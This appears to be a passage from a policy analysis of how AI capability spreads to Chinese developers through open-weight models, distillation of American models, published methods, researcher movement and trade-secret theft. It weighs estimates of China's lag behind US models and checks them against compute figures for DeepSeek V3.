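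An analyst who uses a catch-up rate shouldn't then subtract several months for distillation, because the rate already includes some of its effect. At a 16-fold rate, a 16-fold computing advantage gives a lead of 7.8 months, fairly close to the observed lag without further adjustment. The institute gets a similar answer by assuming slower progress and then subtracting the effect of distillation. The observed lag can't show which description is right, but they have different implications. If distillation closes half of a 13-month lead, blocking it could roughly double America's current lead. If most of the catch-up comes from methods that spread anyway, blocking distillation would add much less to the lead.

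### Who benefits from better methods

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of capability. The performance effect is that each developer that has the methods can reach a higher level with the computing power it already has.

Suppose that a capability currently takes a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and that methods become ten times as efficient each year. Three developers can use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP per training run, and these amounts never change. The first can train a model with the capability today, the second in a year and the third in two years. This spread to developers with less computing power is the access effect. Efficiency gains also improve the models each developer can train, which is the performance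 effect. In a year, the first developer's run will be as effective as one of 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, so it will be able to train a more capable model by the time the second developer matches its old one.

The second developer therefore stays one year behind, even though it can eventually do everything the first can do now. If methods improved 100-fold a year, it would be only six months behind. Chip counts can help predict who will reach a new capability first and how long others will take, but they are a poor basis for predicting that a developer will never reach it. The delay matters most for dangerous capabilities, because it gives the first developer and its government time to prepare before others reach them.

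The example assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time. Leading developers keep many of their methods secret, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how outsiders can reconstruct them. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. If methods improve threefold a year and a trailing developer gets each one seven months late, it needs about 1.9 times as much computing power as the leader for the same result. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that adds three months to the lead.

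Trailing developers could cancel this advantage by finding better methods. Shortages give Chinese developers a strong reason to be efficient, and Chinese developers have made some important discoveries. But Epoch AI's Anson Ho, cited by ChinaTalk, argues that there is little reason to expect developers with less computing power to discover improvements faster. Developers with more chips can run more experiments and copy the methods that Chinese developers publish.

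A method may also save more computing power in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI warns that the usual definition of effective compute assumes the same saving at every scale. If a new method tripled efficiency at 10^26 FLOP but raised it by only 50% at 10^24, a developer training at the larger scale would have 200 times as much effective compute as one training at the smaller scale, rather than 100 times. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year, its lead would be about 25 months rather than 22. If the method worked best in small runs, the gap between developers would close faster than a count of their chips suggests.

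## Capability gained from released models and their outputs

A developer can get a model similar to a leader's without repeating the leader's training run. It can download a model that another company has trained, or train its own on a stronger model's answers. Neither method leaves a customs record or needs many chips, so both can make a country's models better than one would expect from its computing power.

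### What a downloaded model provides

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of the whole training run at once. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which would take about 1,600 H100s 90 days to train, is a 470-gigabyte file at 16 bits per parameter.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, which take up 1,000 gigabytes. Two servers with eight H100s each together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for one copy and some working space. The 757 H100s that a data center can offer Chinese companies under BIS's threshold could therefore run 47 copies, each answering many users at once. The same chips would take about eight years to complete a training run the size of GPT-5's.

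The recipient can also train the model further, for instance on its own documents or in its own language. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its reasoning model, R1, and released the results. This also happens across borders. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developer could lawfully learn from Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi.

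A download doesn't include the training data, the failed experiments or the systems that the developer used for reinforcement learning, so the recipient can't easily make the next version. The recipient also needs chips to serve the model to many users. CFR points out that Kimi K3 runs on advanced chips in the cloud, and that American firms make almost all such chips. Counting a country's chips therefore still helps to judge how widely it could use a downloaded model.

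Nobody has a good measure of how far released models have spread. Download counts are a poor guide because a company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, while a student downloads it ten times. Counts of derivative models give a version compressed to fit on a laptop the same weight as one that took months of further training. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026. But Epoch AI warns that most people who use Anthropic's Claude models probably don't go through OpenRouter, so its rankings make Chinese models look more popular than they are.

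### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models at four months on its Capabilities Index. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates the index many times with randomly resampled test results. An open-weight model counts as catching up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous, since a model that is probably still slightly worse can pass. If the open-weight model's main estimate had to match the earlier leader's, the gap would be six months.

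Some other estimates are shorter and others are longer. The UK tests reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* found a lag of four to seven months, and a September estimate by Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware, was three to six. Asia Society puts the gap between American and Chinese models generally at two to three months, which is shorter than most test results support. These figures overlap heavily with estimates of China's lag because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

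The gap between the best open-weight models and the leading models limits how far a chip shortage can hold a country back. A country that had never trained a model could still use one about four to six months behind the leaders if it had a few servers to run it. If an analyst correctly predicted from the country's chip imports that the models it could train would lag by two years, that figure would still overstate the lag in the models it could use.

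This limit lasts only while strong developers keep releasing their models. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but later moved towards closed ones, and Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was doing the same. Baidu moved towards open ones after R1's success. If every leading developer stopped releasing models, downloaded copies would still work but would fall further behind each month.

### Why copying answers costs less than finding them

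Companies often distill their own models legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese developers that distill American models against the owners' terms.

Distillation saves computing power because the weaker model learns from a stronger model's solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to find good solutions itself. If the weaker model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, it generates a million tokens for every correct solution. A stronger model that succeeds four times in five needs only 12,500 tokens. If the weaker model never succeeds, reinforcement learning has no correct attempt to reward, but the weaker model can still learn each step from the stronger model's solution.

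CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how developers also use stronger American models to write practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade answers. Grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a model has correctly translated a large piece of software into another programming language.

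According to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, DeepSeek tested distillation by training a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This increase doesn't show how well the small model would have done if DeepSeek had spent the same effort on reinforcement learning instead.

Training a model on another model's outputs takes little compute. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI estimates for R1. This excludes the compute used to pre-train the student, which the developer can avoid by downloading an open-weight model such as Qwen. Someone with few chips can therefore combine the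 two channels by training a released model on another model's outputs.

How much of the teacher's ability carries over depends on the size of the student and on the test. Epoch AI compares R1 with Qwen models trained on its answers:

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
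| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model is less than five points behind its teacher on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA. An analyst who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much the model had learned.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer get close to the leaders across many kinds of task with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an American open-weight model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developer also used other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the effect of distillation.

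### How much Chinese developers have collected

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. It attributes five large collections of Claude's answers to Chinese companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Messages | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
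| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 20,000 |

The companies collected about 190 million messages in total, and Alibaba accounted for four-fifths of them. The collection periods differ so much that the totals are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek collected about half as many messages as Moonshot AI, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

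Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting 16 million messages. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that those messages contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same length per message, the 190 million messages in the later collection would contain 1.8 to 4.7 trillion. CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked answers that DeepSeek is thought to have used in training R1. By that comparison, even a small part of the later collection would be a lot of data.

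Much of the output these companies got from Claude may not have been training material. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its messages to Claude to clean up data it had already collected, and that Moonshot AI passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers. Alibaba also used Claude for help with its research.

At the 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour that Corvino assumed, generating the whole collection would take 1,000 to 2,700 H100s running for three months outside China. That is at most a thousandth of the 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese companies. If distillation really is worth several months of progress, that gain required the transfer of very little computing power, and counting chips would not reveal it.

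Anthropic is the main source for all this, and it is an interested party. It competes with the companies it accuses, has consistently supported export restrictions, and argues in a policy paper that America mainly has to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Only Anthropic has the full account records, so outsiders can't check which company sent which messages. Anthropic also says its own research found large gains from fewer messages than these companies collected, but its report gives no results.

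Other sources lend some support to Anthropic's accusations. CNAS notes that OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had been systematically copying American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The six include four of the most relevant companies from Anthropic's February and September accusations: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

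Chinese researchers have found signs of copying as well. In a test by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described by the Jamestown Foundation, answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified the model as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers are suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because a model could learn them in ordinary pre-training from the many chatbot answers on the internet.

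CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't keep distilling if it weren't helping them. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the entire collection would cost between $9 million and $24 million. CNAS estimates that the training runs needed to measure the benefit properly would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so distillation could be well worth the money even if it shortened China's lag by only a few weeks.

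### Testing the half-the-lead estimate

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of America's expected 13-month lead. It based this on comparing the real world with one in which Chinese developers have the same chips and staff but can't train on American models' answers. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly says in the Economist article that the gap could almost double without distillation.

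The institute's estimate of 6.5 months equals a fourfold saving in computing power. A twofold saving would equal 3.2 months, and a sixfold saving 8.4 months. Epoch AI's "several times" covers most of this range, so the estimate is plausible, but half or even a third of it would be plausible too.

The institute's estimate that distillation narrows the gap by 6.5 months would be hard to defend if the American advantage in computing power were smaller. A sevenfold advantage should put Chinese models nine months behind. Subtracting 6.5 months would leave them only two and a half months behind, less than nearly every test has found. Either the true ratio for leading developers is close to 16, or distillation narrows the gap by less than the institute thinks.

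The estimate may also attribute the effects of other kinds of copying to distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice its actual lag, if it couldn't follow the United States. That is close to the institute's result, but ChinaTalk's figure covers everything a follower gains from a leader, including published methods, espionage and cheaper access to training tasks that American developers have already used. If those three gains are worth two or three months together, distillation accounts for only about four months.

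The institute's estimate doesn't account for what Chinese developers would do without Claude. They could pay experts to write training data, build more reinforcement learning tasks or distill open-weight models, including American ones. CNAS says China's industry for expert data and training tasks is underdeveloped, so replacing Claude would take time. The immediate loss could therefore be close to the institute's estimate even if the permanent loss were much smaller.

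America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* also argues for a large effect, but on different grounds. It claims that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because their developers copy each new American model, and that independent innovation would not produce such a steady gap. But the formula for computing power also predicts a steady gap, without any copying, when the American computing advantage and the growth rate of effective compute stay the same. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing gap hasn't changed much, so the steady lag is weak evidence that distillation has a large effect.

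### The case for Chinese originality

Several of China's leading developers deny that distillation is behind their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Some American and independent researchers also think its effect is exaggerated. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, called the distillation campaigns serious but said they don't fully explain how Chinese companies built world-class models. He pointed to the original work in those companies' published papers and the large share of Chinese researchers at the main AI conferences.

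Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from leading models give reasoning training a very good start but argues that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. This fits how reinforcement learning works. Copied solutions are most useful when a model rarely succeeds alone, because a model that succeeds fairly often can learn from its own attempts. Epoch AI also expects that developers who distill will still need large-scale reinforcement learning for their models to reason well across many kinds of task.

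In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert describes the benefits of distillation as uneven. They can be huge for a skill that a developer hasn't yet built the systems to train, but most distillation is fairly ordinary work such as cleaning up existing data. A single estimate of how much distillation contributes across China could therefore be too high for DeepSeek, which has strong training methods of its own, and too low for a newcomer. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before adding restrictions.

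### Closing a gap without taking the lead

AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any outside model. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap with Claude but would make it hard to overtake Claude. The Information gave a different but compatible reason, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

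Zhang's technical argument is sound within its scope. A model trained to imitate Claude learns what Claude can already do, and as it approaches Claude's ability, fewer of Claude's answers are better than its own. Copying also takes time. If a developer spent a month collecting answers, three months training and a month testing, it would release its model five months after the one it copied. By then the American company would often have a newer model. AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after an American release.

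American companies can lengthen that delay by withholding their best models from the public. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't publicly available. ChinaTalk reasons that if American developers held back every new model for another six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' best models might not change much.

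A developer that copies a stronger model could still overtake it. It could use distillation to reach Claude's level cheaply, then use its own chips for further reinforcement learning. It could also combine the strengths of several teacher models. But it would be competing on experiments and computing power, where most Chinese developers are weakest. Some Chinese researchers add that if AI systems begin to build their own successors, developers that rely on distillation may lack the infrastructure to keep up.

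ByteDance's ban could provide some of the best evidence on how much distillation helps. Zhang acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result, which ByteDance can tolerate because it has other sources of revenue. If its models fell from six months behind to 12 while other Chinese companies stayed at six, the institute's estimate would look about right. If they fell only to eight, distillation would seem much less important. This comparison works only if ByteDance's access to chips stays fairly steady, which is far from certain after the November rule on renting them.

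### The countermeasures of late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to make distillation harder. They moved to fix a flaw, found in August, that exposed their models' reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer. Anthropic also checks some customers' identities, blocks requests that look like distillation and now charges for some of the requests it refuses. According to the Economist article, Anthropic says these measures have cut the data collected through distillation by 90% to 99%, though they may not stay effective. They might also cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue.

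A 99% cut would still leave 1.9 million of the 190 million messages, which at Lambert's estimate would contain 18 to 47 billion tokens. That is several times the 4 billion that Epoch AI says are enough to distill R1. The remaining messages may be much less valuable if they lack the model's reasoning, so hiding the reasoning could matter more than reducing the number of messages. Anthropic's figure also covers only its own models. Anthropic says that when Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempts to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

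The new measures also cannot undo what Chinese developers have already learned. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has trained on answers from American models, others can distill that company's model. If the model is open-weight, they can distill it on their own computers, where American companies cannot block them.

Signs of an effect had appeared by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek was struggling after losing access to American models' reasoning, and says that the gap, previously three to six months, could grow to an estimated nine. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which lowered Chinese models' relative scores, so less distillation can't explain the whole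 difference.

The nine-month figure is also best read as a forecast. China's lag, measured as the time since an American model reached the same level, can grow by at most one month per month, even if Chinese progress stops. Growing from four and a half months, the middle of the earlier range, to nine would therefore take at least four and a half months. The flaw in the American models had become known only in August, and Chinese developers kept releasing models after that.

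Chinese companies also began to lose access to rented chips in November, which makes the effect of the countermeasures even harder to isolate. Comparing developers might help separate the two. If developers that rent few foreign chips slow down as much as those that rent many, the loss of answers from American models is the more likely cause. If the slowdown is mostly among companies that depend on data centers in Southeast Asia, the loss of chips is probably the bigger problem.

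## Capability carried by publications, documentation and engineers

A developer can also save computing power by learning how another company built its model. This knowledge spreads through papers, code, internal documents and engineers who change jobs, and it leaves no customs record either.

### How knowledge replaces chips

Better methods make training runs cheaper. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, reprint the abstract of DeepSeek's May 2024 paper on its V2 model, in which DeepSeek reports that V2 cost 42.5% less to train than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model. A developer that got the same saving by reading the paper could use 5,750 chips for training that previously took 10,000.

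A follower that knows what a leader has learned can also skip some experiments. Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power for research and uses 80 for experiments and 20 for the final training run of its best model. A follower with 10 units that divided them the same way would have only two for its final run, a tenth of the leader's. If the leader's results let it skip half of its experiments, it could use six units for the final run. The leader's run would then be only about three times as large, though a comparison of the two companies' chips would still show a tenfold gap.

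### Papers, code and experience

A technical report can explain which ideas worked, but engineers still have to turn them into fast software. DeepSeek's V2 paper, for example, introduced a way to compress the working memory a model keeps of text it has already read. DeepSeek says this made the memory 93.3% smaller. Engineers who want the same saving have to write a program that compresses the memory without slowing the chips down.

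Published code removes much of that work. It can include details that a paper leaves out, such as how to divide a model among thousands of chips and when those chips should exchange results. But code optimized for one chip may be less useful on another. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites the analyst Ben Thompson's point that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow links, such as the H800. A developer with faster links would probably gain less by copying these improvements.

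Experience is the hardest form of knowledge to write down. In a large training run, chips fail and the model's error rate can suddenly jump, forcing engineers to return to an earlier saved version. If a company had to repeat two days' work ten times, a 60-day run would take 80 days. DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier version while training V3, but a reader can't learn from that statement how to rescue a failing run.

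Some of DeepSeek's experience came from outside AI laboratories. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, reportedly had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, and high-frequency trading gave it strong reasons to make its computers as fast as possible. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that leading American AI companies also recruit engineers from high-frequency trading.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

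A method can spread quickly even when its inventor explains very little, as happened with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics questions.

OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1's results improved with more of this training and more time to reason before answering. It didn't publish the algorithm, the training problems or the details of the rewards, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

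Competitors could still infer from o1's success that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, previously an expensive gamble, could work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because others believe the goal is within reach once one developer has succeeded.

DeepSeek had already published an important part of the method, GRPO, in February 2024. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and the software compares each answer's score with the group's average. This saves computing power because the developer doesn't have to train a second model to estimate how well the first is doing.

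DeepSeek had to find the rest by experiment. It built a model called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning, without first training it on worked examples. R1-Zero learned to reason, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples at the start and divided the training into several stages. It also tried grading individual steps of reasoning and searching through many possible solutions, but neither approach worked well enough to keep.

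DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, just over four months after OpenAI announced o1. Its paper described the successful method and the failed attempts, so readers could avoid repeating the failures. CSIS reports that researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers, and that American companies began adapting DeepSeek's techniques. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reasoning mode, in February. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models, which it had trained using GRPO, in April.

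These dates are only a rough guide to how fast the knowledge spread. Epoch AI mentions a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, the five months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release greatly overstate how long Anthropic took to learn it. But OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer than the dates suggest.

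Chinese developers also had the method before they had the full capability. DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched o1 on reasoning tasks, and Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that R1 needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. But no Chinese model beat o1's score on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index until July 2025.

### Counting researchers by their papers

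Conference papers are a convenient source of data on expertise because they name their authors and the authors' employers. The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, samples authors of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It uses the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a stand-in for origin. The figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*:

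| Share of researchers | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Of all researchers, those from China | 29% | 47% |
| Of all researchers, those at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Of all researchers, those at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Of those at US institutions, those from China | 27% | 38% |

Multiplying the US institutions' share of the world's top researchers by the share of their researchers who came from China shows that people from China working in the United States made up about 16% of the world's top researchers in both 2019 and 2022, even though the overall US share fell. But the total number of top researchers from China grew much faster than the number in the United States, and the proportion of them working in the United States fell from 56% in 2019 to about a third in 2022.

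The trend seems to have continued. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites Economist figures showing that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China. AI World counted the affiliations on all the papers accepted that year, and KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing came first and Google second. These are good indicators of China's supply of researchers, but Tsinghua's lead doesn't mean that it could train a better model than Google.

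Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also followed up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who came from China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who moved to Chinese institutions could plausibly be between 5% and 17%.

A few returnees can matter a great deal, however, and a count of researchers gives them the same weight as anyone else who moved. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

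### The researchers behind DeepSeek

Two studies of DeepSeek seem to show much more movement back to China. Zegart and Johnston, writing for Stanford's Hoover Institution, looked up the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just a year.

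The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that covered seven papers and 356 authors. Among the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5% had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China.

These results are compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's because the studies selected people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States and checked who had left, while Zegart and Johnston started with people who wrote a Chinese company's papers, a group that includes few of those who emigrated and stayed abroad. If 1,000 Chinese researchers moved to the United States and 900 stayed, a study of the companies in China that hired the other 100 would find that almost all their US-trained staff had returned, but it would miss the 900 who stayed.

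OpenAlex also appears to have confused some authors with other people of the same name. The American affiliations in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer center, and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. The study also lists Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he co-founded High-Flyer in China in 2015. Such errors would record foreign careers for people who never left China, so the true share trained entirely there could be well above half. They would also make the researchers' citation counts an unreliable measure of experience.

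Author lists can also be too broad. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 30 worked only on labeling data and 17 were business or compliance staff.

These counts miss many of the people who know how to run large training jobs. An engineer who keeps 20,000 chips working together may never write a paper, and a company that wants to keep a method secret has good reason to stop the method's inventor from publishing. The 85 DeepSeek authors without known affiliations in the 2026 update may include people like this. A national count also leaves out moves between companies in the same country, which can be just as important when comparing companies.

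Stanford's AI Index estimates migration differently, using LinkedIn profiles to calculate each country's net gain or loss of people with AI skills per 10,000 LinkedIn members. This captures engineers who don't publish, but it depends on what members list on their profiles. It also works poorly for China, where LinkedIn closed its last local service in 2023. The net rate counts every worker with AI skills equally, so it wouldn't show if a company lost the five people who knew how to train its best model.

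### The theft of Google's documents

Some engineers take documents with them illegally. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023.

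The documents described Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets their chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. They could help a competitor get more work from its own hardware. If a company used them to raise its utilization from 30% to 40%, 9,000 chips could do the work that previously took 12,000, and no trade record would show the gain. The material on Google's own chips would be harder to use without similar hardware.

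Ding planned to use his knowledge commercially. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed building systems to train large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's 10,000-chip platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he also had an intern use his Google identification card to make it seem he was in the office while he was in China.

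In August 2026, the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions but let his theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The judge found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

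*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, two years of supervised release and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing. The State Department has also sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

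The espionage ruling matters less for judging capability than in law, because a private Chinese developer could use the documents as easily as a state laboratory could. The convictions establish only that Ding stole the documents, not how much computing power the theft saved anyone. One case also cannot show how common such thefts are. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, almost two years after the uploads began, so recent thefts are probably missing from any list of known cases.

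### The decline in publication

Leading American companies now publish less about how they build their best models. In 2017, Google described the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in enough detail for others to build one. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and training method. Counting papers might not reveal this change, because a company can publish as many as before while leaving out its most valuable methods.

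Secrecy can weaken followers' results as well as delay them. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 knew the outline of its design but not its detailed architecture or training methods. According to Epoch AI, their system scored 80.3% on a measure of how well it predicted protein structures, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

But companies can't keep a method to themselves if others discover it independently. CSIS found that American companies already knew some of the methods DeepSeek published but hadn't disclosed them, while other DeepSeek methods were new. American developers could get new ideas from DeepSeek's publications, and everyone else could also learn some of the methods that American companies had kept secret.

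### Whether talent can make up for fewer chips

Developers trying to catch up need chips even when they know which methods work, because they have to adapt each method to their own model and data. A developer that can run only small tests may also wrongly reject a method that, like the Transformer, saves the most compute in large training runs.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If copying the leaders' results were enough, they would have little reason to experiment so much. Together, they spent less than a tenth as much on computing in 2025 as Anthropic did.

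Epoch AI's Anson Ho examined whether talented researchers could make up for a tenfold disadvantage like this one. Developers with few chips have a strong reason to be efficient, and they can also take more risks because a small run costs less if it fails.

Ho thinks the leaders' advantages are stronger. They can run more experiments and pay more for good researchers. He estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of computing power, also produced many of the most important advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models.

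He thinks copying the leaders doesn't close the gap either. Economists have found that when other companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. This suggests a much smaller benefit than a follower with a tenth of the chips would need, although market value isn't a direct measure of computing efficiency. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

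Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably can't fully compete at the frontier, although a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. His case is persuasive for methods that both sides can use. If a leader with ten times as many chips as a follower also has a secret method that triples efficiency, its effective compute is 30 times the follower's. Copying the method brings the ratio back to ten but can't lower it further. For that, the follower would have to use less compute on experiments or find better methods and keep them secret.

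## Checking the inference against models that were released

Analysts can test the inference from chips to capability by applying it to past cases and comparing the results with the models that developers released. It has produced both underestimates and overestimates. Two Chinese developers with few visible chips released better models than many analysts expected. Malaysia imported enough AI hardware to train several leading models but has not produced one.

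### DeepSeek V3 and R1

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of 2024. Trade data for that year had given analysts little reason to expect much from the company. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, more than a year after BIS had stopped sales of the H800 to China. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) contrasts the company's 2,048 H800s with the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in the clusters of companies such as Google, Meta and ByteDance.

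DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to rebuild its training compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, about 18 times too much.

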